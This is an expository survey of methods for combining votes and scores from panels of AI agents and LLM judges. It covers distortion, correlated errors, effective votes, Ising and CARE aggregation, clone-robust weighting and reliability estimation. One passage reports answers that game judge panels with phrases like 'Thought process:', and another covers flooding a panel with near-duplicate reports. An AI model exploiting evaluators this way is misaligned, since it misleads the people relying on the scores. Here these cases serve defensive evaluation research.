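Suppose the three agents' scores are true utilities on a common scale. Majority rule picks A, which has a mean of 5.67, although B's mean is 8, or 1.41 times as high. Picking B could also be the wrong choice, because the rewritten scores produce the same rankings but give A a mean of 9 and B a mean of 3.33, a ratio of 2.7. The loss from majority rule can be far larger. If two agents value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while the third values A at 0 and B at 1, majority rule picks A even though B's mean is 50 times as high.

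Distortion measures how much a rule loses by using rankings without the utilities behind them. It thus assumes that utilities can be compared between agents, which Arrow rejected. Alipour and Goyal (2026) note in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that in the traditional version, where everyone ranks the items exactly by utility, Borda's and Copeland's rules have no upper limit on distortion.

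Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, get better results by assuming that people choose partly at random. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(u(x)-u(y))}}.$$

A higher $\beta$ means more consistent choices. The randomness is useful because agents with weak preferences change their answers more often, so the pooled votes contain some information about preference strength. If we divide the three agents' scores by 10 and set $\beta = 5$, agents 1 and 2 each pick A 62% of the time, while agent 3 picks B 99% of the time. A wins only 42% of the pooled comparisons, so B, which has the higher mean score, ranks first. With the same scores and $\beta = 20$, agents 1 and 2 each pick A 88% of the time, and A wins 59% of the pooled comparisons. As the agents' choices become more consistent, the result approaches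 a plain majority vote.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many items. This is close to $\beta/2$ when $\beta$ is large. They show that Borda's distortion is at most the square of this figure, and Alipour and Goyal later proved a limit of twice the figure for both Borda's and Copeland's rules. The new limit is lower when $\beta$ is above about 3.8. The table uses whichever limit is lower for Borda's rule:

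| β | Chance of picking the favourite when it leads by 0.1 | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 5.07 |
| 20 | 88% | 10.0 | 20.0 |

For large $\beta$, Borda's limit is nearly exact, because Gölz and colleagues found cases where its distortion is close to $\beta$.

A rule called *maximal lotteries* has the best possible guarantee. It picks an item at random, with probabilities such that no other item or lottery would beat it by majority on average. It always picks A in the five-agent example, and gives each plan a one-third chance in Condorcet's cycle. It doesn't produce a full ranking.

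Some loss is unavoidable because very different populations can produce the same votes. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and 20% of people value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 80% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every pair of answers then splits the votes about evenly, so the votes don't show that the first answer has an average utility of 0.20 and each of the others only 0.08.

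These results also apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. In the worst case, its top model could provide about $\beta$ times less average utility than another model on the list. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under some ways of choosing which models to pair. They find this concerning because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

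The losses can be even worse in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits one Bradley–Terry score to many people's choices and then trains a language model to produce high-scoring answers. Developers normally keep the trained model close to the original, and under this restriction RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. The scores fit the most frequently compared answers at the expense of the others, so if the restriction keeps the model away from those frequent answers, training selects among answers whose scores are badly wrong. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that applies the idea of maximal lotteries, still has the best possible distortion guarantee.

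Typical losses may be much smaller than the worst case. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, then measured the loss on held-out ratings. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group that did worst. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08.

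A panel of AI agents also has an advantage over a crowd of voters, because a developer can ask each agent the same question hundreds of times. As Gölz and colleagues note, enough repeated choices by one person would reveal that person's utilities, apart from the zero point. But utilities estimated this way can be compared across agents only if all the agents have the same $\beta$, which is another assumption about comparability. Some statistical models estimate a separate noise level for each judge, but choices alone can't distinguish an agent with strong preferences from one that answers consistently. An agent running at temperature zero rarely changes its answer, so a statistical model with a shared $\beta$ would treat even its slightest preference as a very strong one.

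## Shared errors and how many independent judgements a panel holds

Combining agents' scores or rankings cancels only the errors the agents don't share. The jury theorem assumes that errors are independent, so a developer needs to know how far a real panel's errors are from being independent.

### Effective votes

Suppose $k$ agents estimate a plan's quality, and each estimate is the true quality plus an error. The errors average zero and have variance $\sigma^2$, and any two agents' errors have correlation $\phi$. The variance of the average error is the sum of $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances, divided by $k^2$:

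$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\phi\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1+(k-1)\phi\bigr].$$

The average of $m$ independent agents has an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$. The two are equal when

$$m = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

This $m$ is the panel's number of *effective votes*. The formula comes from survey sampling, and *Decision System Engineering* (2026) applies it to committees of people and juries of language models.

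If the errors are uncorrelated, nine agents have nine effective votes. If the errors are identical, they have one. With a correlation of 0.391, they have 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. More agents of the same kind add very little:

| Agents | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1 | 1.68 | 1.95 | 2.18 | 2.43 | 2.52 |

The number of independent judgements a panel holds can never exceed $1/\phi$, or about 2.6. Each agent's error can be split into a part that all the agents share and a private part, and $\phi$ is the shared part's fraction of the variance. The limit exists because averaging shrinks the private parts but leaves the shared part unchanged.

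For right-or-wrong verdicts, the error is 1 when a judge is wrong and 0 when it is right. Two judges that are each wrong on 32% of items would both be wrong on 10% of them if their errors were independent. A correlation of 0.391 raises this to 19%. (Effective votes measure the precision of an average, so they are only a rough guide to how often a majority vote is right.)

### Nine judges from seven families

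Guneet Kohli measured the 0.391 in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli gave nine language models three sets of questions about how statements relate. In two of the sets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge says whether one statement implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The man is asleep on the train" neither implies nor contradicts "The man is going to work". In the third set, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two hypotheses.

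Each set had 1,000 items, chosen so that people disagreed little on a third of them, somewhat on another third and a lot on the rest. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct. On MNLI, the 36 pairs of judges had error correlations from 0.161 to 0.603, with an average of 0.391. The formula assumes that all pairs are equally correlated, but a second method without that assumption gave almost the same answer, 2.16 effective votes.

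To find out what the shared errors cost, Kohli simulated nine judges that made the same kinds of mistakes at the same rates as the real ones, but independently. The simulation allowed for some items being harder than others. Kohli also repeated the test on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
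| Majority vote of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Panel's shortfall, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 6.8 |

The panel beat its best judge only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. A panel can still be useful to a developer without an answer key, who wouldn't know which judge to pick because the best one was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel scored 4.5 points higher than a judge chosen at random would on average.

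Unanimous votes were also much less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

The correlation barely changed when Kohli asked the judges differently. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5 each left the panel with between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered the number to 1.94.

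People's errors were less alike. Ten human labels per item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. But this comparison is biased in people's favour, because the correct answer is whichever label most of the 100 people chose. If 80 of them misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counts as the correct answer.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much. Kohli tried Dawid–Skene, a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone, and a vote weighted by accuracy on items with known answers. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated one on any dataset. A third method, which also used the correlations, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. Closing the gap is a demanding standard, though, because weighting votes can't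 add independent judgements that the panel never made.

### Shared errors or a shared reading

The biggest doubt about the study is whether its labels are correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. However, 36 of the 51 came from the third of items on which people disagreed most, and an average of 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer. In 26 cases, the judges' wrong answer was "contradiction". The judges may apply a broader definition of contradiction than most people do, and that shared reading would be an error only if the majority's reading is right.

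Ambiguous items can't fully explain the panel's shared errors. The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench has one fixed correct choice per pair.

The nine judges are also no longer among the strongest models; GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, for example, date from 2024. Newer models make fewer errors, but there is no strong reason to expect those errors to be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate models.

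Later studies of other models also found shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors on difficult science questions, but that comparison covers only 46 questions.

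### Mixing model families

Choosing judges from different developers would have helped little in Kohli's panel. Judges from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than judges from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families, the most similar being Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel had, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

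Lower correlation doesn't guarantee fewer shared mistakes either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, this happens at a rate of

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two models each accept 17% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, they both accept the same false claim 8.0% of the time. If it is 0.26, they do so 6.6% of the time. But if one model in the less correlated pair accepts 22% of false claims instead, the rate rises to 7.8%. A developer who picks a judge for its independence can easily lose the benefit if that judge is less accurate.

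The researchers compared 15 open-weight models. They used simple classifiers that read from a model's internal activations whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so testing particular pairs makes more sense than relying on the developers' names.

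Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept the statement that 61 is less than 72 and also the opposite statement, they share an error. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted in their written answers. It misses every case where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one. A panel that ranks answers could use a similar check by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders. If two judges both choose the first answer each time, they share at least one error, unless the answers are equally good.

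### Discounting votes that go together

If some judges tend to err together, an aggregation rule can give their agreement less weight. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are each right 70% of the time and always give the same answer, while judge 3 is right 80% of the time and errs independently. Judges 1 and 2 vote yes, judge 3 votes no, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. A developer who treats all three as independent would calculate odds of 7/3 × 7/3 × 1/4 = 1.36 for yes, a 58% chance. But judge 2 always votes with judge 1, so its vote adds no information. The correct odds are 7/3 × 1/4 = 0.58, a 37% chance of yes, so the better answer is no.

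Real judges are neither perfect copies nor fully independent, so the size of the discount has to come from data. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, estimate it with a model that physicists first used for magnets. If $J_j$ is 1 when judge $j$ votes yes and 0 when it votes no, the probability of a set of votes when the true answer is $y$ is

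$$P(J \mid y) \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Bigr).$$

The number $h_j$ controls how readily judge $j$ votes yes. The coupling $W_{jk}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ vote yes together more often than their separate tendencies would produce. The method doesn't need to be given the correct answers, because it alternates between estimating them from the votes and estimating $h$ and $W$ from those estimated answers.

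If the couplings are the same whichever answer is correct, the best rule is a weighted vote with a threshold that accounts for the couplings. If they differ, the amount of agreement is also evidence about the answer. For example, if judges tend to vote alike when the true answer is yes and split when it is no, even a nearly unanimous "no" can suggest that the answer is yes. The researchers prove that in an extreme case, where each judge alone is no better than a coin toss, a rule that assumes independence gains no information from the votes, however many there are, while the correct model gets almost every answer right with enough votes.

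They tested the method with ten judges, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic and whether a summary is accurate:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same couplings for both answers | Ising, separate couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxicity | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
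| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The better Ising model beat the weighted vote by about 7 to 10 points. This seems to conflict with Kohli's conclusion that the aggregation method hardly matters, but Kohli didn't test Ising models. The table leaves out the single judges, so it doesn't show whether the Ising models beat the best judge.

How often the correction changes an answer depends on the votes. In a constructed example with three judges, one combination of votes gives yes a 97% chance if the judges are assumed to be independent, when its true chance is 4%, but that combination comes up only about once in 400 items. The method also needs a long record, because each pair of judges has its own coupling and ten judges form 45 pairs. The researchers fitted these couplings to between 1,000 and 3,000 items. A panel that meets once to rank eight plans has no comparable data.

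### Separating quality from what else the judges like

Judges may also err together because they respond to something other than quality, such as length. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin et al., 2026) models each judge's scores as depending on a few hidden factors that affect many judges, and on direct links between particular judges. The inverse of the scores' covariance matrix then equals $S - L$, where $S$ is mostly zeros, with an entry for each pair of directly linked judges, and the rank of $L$ is the number of hidden factors. CARE estimates both matrices, takes the strongest factor in $L$ to be quality, and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it. A second version, for yes-or-no judgements and preferences, uses the links to find three groups of judges whose scores are independent of one another given the hidden factors, then estimates the factors from how the groups' scores vary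 together.

The researchers tested CARE on 12 datasets, with 11 to 20 small models as judges. CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. Its largest improvement over a majority vote was 26.8%. On that dataset, plain averaging was also much better than the majority vote, and CARE's error was 9% lower than the average's. Across the six datasets, CARE improved on averaging by 5% to 33%.

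One of the two versions of CARE was the most accurate method on five of the other six datasets. But the better version varied by dataset, and the other could be less accurate than a majority vote. On a dataset of preferences between Reddit replies, one version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, compared with 62.6% for a majority vote.

CARE also helped against answers that exploit the judges' weaknesses. A majority vote accepted 67.4% of wrong answers that used the phrase "Thought process:" to trick the judges, while CARE accepted none. CARE helped less when the trick was the word "Solution", lowering the acceptance rate from 55.8% to 37.1%.

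CARE's weak point is its assumption that the strongest shared factor is quality. If length affects every judge's scores more than quality does, CARE will treat length as quality and give the most weight to the judges that favour length most. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that any error common to all judges remains after averaging and causes no disagreement, so scores alone can't identify it without further assumptions. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice of factor against a small set of items that people have rated, which seems well worth the effort.

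### Limiting near-duplicates

Some dependence has a simpler cause: the same agent is in the panel several times. A developer might run one model with five slightly different prompts, or somebody who wants plan A to win might submit fifty near-identical reports in its favour. *Clone-robust weighting* limits the influence gained by adding such copies.

If every pair of reports were either identical or unrelated, copies could share a single vote. Real near-duplicates come in degrees, and any fixed cut-off would treat some almost equally similar pairs differently. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, therefore average over many cut-offs. In the simplest version of their method, the steps are:

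1. Choose a measure of distance between reports, and the greatest distance $\alpha$ at which two reports can still count as similar.
2. For a cut-off $r$ between 0 and $\alpha$, link every two reports whose distance is at most $r$.
3. Put two reports in the same group if they are linked to each other and to exactly the same other reports. Give every group the same total weight, and divide it equally within the group.
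4. Average each report's weight over all cut-offs from 0 to $\alpha$.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1. Fifty reports for plan A are all 0.1 apart, and a single report for plan B is more than 1 away from all of them. For cut-offs below 0.1, no reports are linked and A has 50/51 of the weight. For the other 90% of cut-offs, the fifty reports form one group and A has half the weight. On average A gets 55%, compared with 98% if every report counted equally. A would still get 55% if there were 5,000 such reports for it instead of fifty.

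The researchers prove in general that the gain from near-duplicates has a limit that doesn't depend on their number. Every report also keeps some weight, and adding copies of one report hardly affects the weights of distant ones. An earlier paper, *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026), developed weights of this kind for benchmarks, where a cluster of similar tasks would otherwise favour models that happen to be good at them. That version worked only in Euclidean space.

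Both papers let the user choose the measure of distance, and this choice determines which agents share a vote. If the user chooses the Kendall distance between rankings, agents that independently find the correct order are at distance 0 and share a vote, even though their agreement is the evidence the panel was meant to provide. If the user compares the wording of reports, a copy with very different wording gets a separate vote.

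### When similar reports rest on separate evidence

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, argues that this problem has no general solution as long as the rule sees only the reports. The name comes from computer security, where a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. Let $\Theta$ be the unknown fact, $R$ the reports that the panel already has and $Z$ a new report. The new report is an *epistemic Sybil* if

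$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0,$$

which means that anyone who has read $R$ learns nothing more about $\Theta$ from $Z$. The definition doesn't mention wording or authorship. Three analysts who predict a bankruptcy from a company's accounts, its bank payments and interviews with its suppliers have separate evidence, even if their reports sound alike. Three who write very different arguments from one credit report do not.

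Two reports are enough to show that you can't tell from reports alone whether they are independent. Suppose yes and no were equally likely beforehand, each report is right 70% of the time, and both are yes. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability that yes is correct is 70%. If they are independent, it is 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%. Any rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both cases, so it will be off by at least 7.2 percentage points in at least one of them.

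A long record of the two agents' answers would help show whether they are independent or copies. Two independent agents that are each 70% accurate disagree on 42% of yes-or-no questions, while copies never disagree. Ising models and effective votes rely on records like this. But a record only shows how the agents usually relate, and two agents that are normally independent may both have read the same misleading article today.

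Bara tested the consequences with a small language model that read invented memos about a fictional company's quarterly revenue. Each memo's figures differed somewhat from the true revenue, and the model also made mistakes in combining them. Bara then pooled several reports into an estimate with a 95% interval. The share of 300 companies whose true revenue fell inside the interval, called *coverage*, should be about 0.95.

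Treating the reports as independent gave a coverage of 0.940 with one report, but only 0.263 with 32 reports on the same memo. The extra reports made the interval much narrower but couldn't correct the memo's error. A method that allowed for the shared memo had coverage between 0.850 and 0.940. Coverage was between 0.940 and 0.953 when the method also allowed for the model making similar mistakes each time it read the memo. Treating reports as independent worked well when 16 reports came from 16 different memos, with a coverage of 0.927.

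Repeated reports on one memo have some value, because extra readings can correct some reading mistakes. In Bara's mathematical model, this value follows the effective-votes formula, with $\phi$ as the share of the error variance that comes from the memo. If the reader also tends to repeat its own mistakes, $\phi$ is higher and the ceiling is lower.

Bara also tested whether a program could count the sources by comparing the reports' explanations. Each test used four reports, which came from either one memo or four. Bara gave their explanations either similar or different wording, without changing the estimates. Changing the wording shifted the program's average count by 1.425, while going from one real source to four shifted it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from zero. However, the explanations came from templates that ignored the memos' contents, so they held no clues to the source.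 The experiment shows that wording can completely mislead such a program, but not how often this happens in practice. The whole study also uses only one small model and one kind of document.

A developer who runs the panel can record which documents each agent read, and Bara's results suggest that these records are a better guide than comparing texts. The records are still incomplete, because two documents may repeat the same rumour, an outside agent may misreport its sources, and agents that read nothing may share errors from their training data.

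Discounting duplicate rankings makes sense only when the panel is estimating a fact. If two agents represent two users who want the same plan, treating the second ranking as a duplicate would take away one user's vote.

Agents' judgements also become dependent when the agents can see one another's answers. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found that agents on a public wiki chose each page, name or wording with a probability close to its share of what they could see.

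## Giving some agents more weight than others

Some agents on a panel are usually better judges than others, so a developer may want to give them more weight. An agent's *reliability weight* is how much influence it gets based on how accurately it judges the quality of the items. These weights are easy to work out if the developer has an answer key, but much harder otherwise.

### With an answer key

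Suppose several agents answer yes-or-no questions, make their errors independently and recognise a yes as well as they recognise a no. Both answers are equally likely beforehand. If agent $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, its vote for yes multiplies the odds of yes by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and its vote for no divides them by the same amount. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the most accurate rule gives each agent the weight

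$$w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

and picks the answer with the larger total.

A simple majority was right only 79% of the time in the earlier panel of one agent with 90% accuracy and two with 60%. The weights are 2.20 for the best agent and 0.41 for each of the others. The two weaker agents together can't outvote the best one, so the weighted vote is right 90% of the time. At least six of the weaker agents would have to vote together to overrule the best one.

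If the three agents are right 75%, 70% and 65% of the time, the weights are 1.10, 0.85 and 0.62. Any two agents outvote the third, so the weighted vote always matches the simple majority. Ties aside, positive weights on a panel of three either leave every majority verdict unchanged or let one agent decide every verdict. In larger panels, weights can also change some verdicts without letting one agent decide them all.

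An agent that is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one that is right 40% of the time gets −0.41, so its yes counts as evidence for no. Weights rise steeply as accuracy approaches 100%, which is a problem when the answer key is short. For example, an agent that gets ten out of ten questions right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight. A common fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every agent's record, which reduces that weight to 2.40.

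### Without an answer key

Dawid–Skene, a method from 1979, estimates the judges' error rates and the correct answers together. For yes-or-no questions it works roughly like this:

1. Take the majority vote on each question as a provisional answer.
2. Count how often each judge votes yes when the provisional answer is yes, and how often when it is no.
3. Treat these counts as the judge's error rates, and use them to recalculate how likely each answer is.
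4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

It may seem odd that votes alone could reveal who is right, but with independent errors they can. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. If $a_{ij}$ is how often judges $i$ and $j$ agree, and each judge has a single accuracy, then

$$2a_{ij}-1 = (2p_i-1)(2p_j-1).$$

Three judges give three such equations, which is enough to solve for three accuracies:

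$$2p_1-1 = \sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}}.$$

In the panel with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the best judge agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. Putting these figures into the formula gives 0.8, so judge 1 is right 90% of the time. Nobody had to look up a single answer. (The equations also fit a panel in which every judge is wrong as often as these are right, so the developer has to assume that the judges mostly beat chance.)

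For rankings, the Bradley–Terry model can do something similar. If a developer fits it to several judges' probabilities at once, the result is the same as averaging the probabilities first, so a careless judge has as much say as a careful one. *Who can we trust?* gives each judge $k$ a number $\sigma_k$ that controls how sharply it reacts to differences in quality:

$$P_k(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)/\sigma_k}}.$$

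When item $i$ scores one point higher than another item, a judge with $\sigma_k = 0.5$ prefers it with a probability of 88%, and a judge with $\sigma_k = 2$ with a probability of 62%. The fitting procedure estimates the scores and every $\sigma_k$ together. A judge whose probabilities don't fit the shared ranking gets a large $\sigma_k$, because a flat curve fits those probabilities best. In the equations for the scores, each judge's disagreement with the model counts in proportion to $1/\sigma_k$, so a disagreement from the judge with $\sigma_k = 0.5$ counts four times as much as an equal one from the judge with $\sigma_k = 2$.

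On standard collections of machine-written text, this method beat both plain averaging and a method that used human labels to rescale the judges' probabilities. The estimated $\sigma_k$ closely tracked how often each judge's preferences formed cycles. This is encouraging, but a judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example if it always prefers the longer answer.

### Strict, lenient and random judges

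Dawid–Skene has to estimate more probabilities per judge when judges rate on a scale. For a five-point scale, it estimates a table of 25 for each judge, one for every combination of true category and rating given. Topical-Chat, a common test set, has 360 dialogue responses, which leaves an average of about 14 ratings per entry, and fewer for the rarer categories. The method also ignores the order of the scale, so it doesn't assume that a judge is more likely to mistake a 5 for a 4 than for a 1.

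Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, borrows a model from educational testing that uses the order. Each item has a hidden quality $\theta$, and judge $i$ gives it at least category $k$ with probability

$$P(Y_i \ge k \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_i\theta-\beta_{ik})}}.$$

The reliability $\alpha_i$ controls how strongly judge $i$'s ratings rise with quality. The thresholds $\beta_{ik}$ describe how the judge uses the scale, and a lenient judge has low thresholds. A five-point scale needs five numbers per judge, one reliability and four thresholds.

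For example, three judges may differ in their chance of giving an item a 4 or a 5. The strict judge has a threshold of 2 and the lenient judge has a threshold of −2, and both have a reliability of 2. The third judge rates almost at random, with a reliability of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.

| Judge | Poor item (θ = −1) | Average item (θ = 0) | Good item (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2% | 12% | 50% |
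| Lenient | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| Nearly random | 48% | 50% | 52% |

A high rating from the strict judge is good evidence that an item is good, and a low rating from the lenient judge is good evidence that an item is poor. When estimating an item's quality, AGORA accounts for this by giving each judge a weight of approximately $\alpha_i^2$ times a factor that is large when the item lies near the judge's thresholds. This gives the strict judge more weight on good items, the lenient judge more weight on poor items, and the random judge almost no weight.

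Judges often rate several qualities, such as coherence and relevance, and AGORA estimates each judge's reliability separately for each quality. It also estimates how the qualities are correlated. An incoherent summary is often less relevant too, so the coherence ratings can help with relevance when there are few items. *Who can we trust?* found that one number per judge was often enough across such qualities, whereas Ahn starts from earlier findings that the best judge of one quality can be among the worst on another. Separate reliabilities are safer if the developer has enough items to estimate them.

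Averaging needs no estimates, so it can still be more accurate when there are very few items. Ahn measures accuracy as the squared correlation between the scores and the true qualities. Averaging is less accurate than a method given every judge's true reliability and thresholds, by a fixed amount $\Delta$ however many items there are. AGORA falls short of that same method by about $\kappa/N$ with $N$ items, where $\kappa$ reflects how hard the judges are to estimate. AGORA therefore overtakes averaging once $N$ exceeds $\kappa/\Delta$, which would be 100 items if $\Delta$ were 0.04 and $\kappa$ were 4. The more the judges differ in reliability, the fewer items this takes. Ahn also proves that Dawid–Skene needs several times as many items as AGORA to be equally accurate, even when the assumptions of both are true.

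On three benchmarks, AGORA's scores correlated better with people's ratings than those of the other score-combining methods tested, on small samples and on the full sets. A version for pairwise comparisons matched or beat the existing pairwise methods. The proofs assume that judges' ratings are independent given an item's true quality, but real judges' ratings are not. Like CARE, AGORA also assumes that quality is what the judges' ratings have in common.

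### The lone expert

All of these methods infer reliability from agreement, so their estimates can be badly wrong when agents make the same errors. Suppose an expert is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions. Two generalists are right on 70% and always give the same answer as each other. The expert agrees with them 68% of the time. The formula for three judges then gives an accuracy of 100% for each generalist and 68% for the expert.

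Dawid–Skene makes the same mistake when it starts from the majority vote, as it usually does, because the majority always gives the generalists' answer. Collecting more votes won't help. A panel of two perfect judges and one that is right 68% of the time would produce exactly the same pattern of votes, so no method that uses only the votes can distinguish that panel from this one.

The problem gets worse when the disagreement is about values. If a panel repeatedly judges which of two replies is kinder, and a minority of agents favors honesty over comfort, these methods will treat the minority's preference as noise and reduce its weight, even though nobody decided that honesty matters less.

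Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, give an example with three pieces of code. Response A is terse but works, B looks polished but has a hidden bug that breaks it, and C is unfinished. One judge is a coding expert and two are generalists. The expert prefers A to B with a probability of 62%, and each generalist does so with a probability of 15%. If the three judges make equally many comparisons, A beats B with a probability of

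$$\frac{0.622+0.148+0.148}{3} \approx 0.306.$$

A pooled Bradley–Terry ranking therefore puts the broken code first, and more data makes this result more likely. A wins the majority 18% of the time with one comparison from each judge, but well under 1% of the time with ten from each. Giving each judge its own sensitivity doesn't help, because a model with one set of scores and positive sensitivities still implies that every judge prefers the same item in each pair.

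### Consensus, sensitivity and disagreement

Yu and colleagues' method, HJA, estimates separate scores for each judge and then splits them up. The log-odds that judge $k$ prefers item $i$ to item $j$ are

$$\gamma_k(\mu_i-\mu_j) + \sum_{\ell} U_{k\ell}\,(V_{i\ell}-V_{j\ell}).$$

The consensus scores $\mu$ are the average of the judges' scores. The sensitivity $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly judge $k$ follows the consensus, and averages 1 across the panel. The sum covers what is left, the *structured disagreement*. Each $\ell$ is a direction in which judges differ, such as caring about correctness more than polish. $V_{i\ell}$ is how far item $i$ lies in that direction, and $U_{k\ell}$ is how much judge $k$ likes or dislikes that direction.

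In the coding example, all three judges have a sensitivity of 1 and there is a single direction of disagreement:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Expert's departure from it | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Expert's scores | 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Each generalist's departure from it | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Each generalist's scores | −0.5 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

The consensus still puts the broken code first. HJA can't identify which judge is the expert, so it would produce the same numbers if the labels "expert" and "generalist" were swapped. But it does add a visible record that one judge disagrees systematically. A developer who sees that record can run the code, which would show which judge is right here.

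The method can do more when the data contain other clues. In one simulation, six judges were reliable on maths and three on coding, and each was nearly random outside its own subject. The methods had no information about which comparisons concerned which subject. HJA recovered the correct ranking in 48 of 50 runs, a model with only sensitivities did so in 35, and the pooled model never did.

Yu and colleagues also tested the three methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, on two other public collections of judgements and on an in-house dataset. They hid some comparisons and measured how often each method predicted the winner:

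| Dataset | Pooled | Sensitivity only | HJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 58% | 58% | 65% |
| MT-Bench | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| UltraFeedback | 61% | 62% | 70% |
| In-house | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Letting judges differ only in sensitivity improved predictions by at most one point. Letting them prefer different things helped much more on the public datasets, and even more for the closest pairs, where predictions improved by 11 to 14 points over the pooled model. So these judges seem to differ more in their standards than in how sharply they apply a common one. However, the test measures only how well a method predicts the judges' choices, not whether the consensus is closer to the truth.

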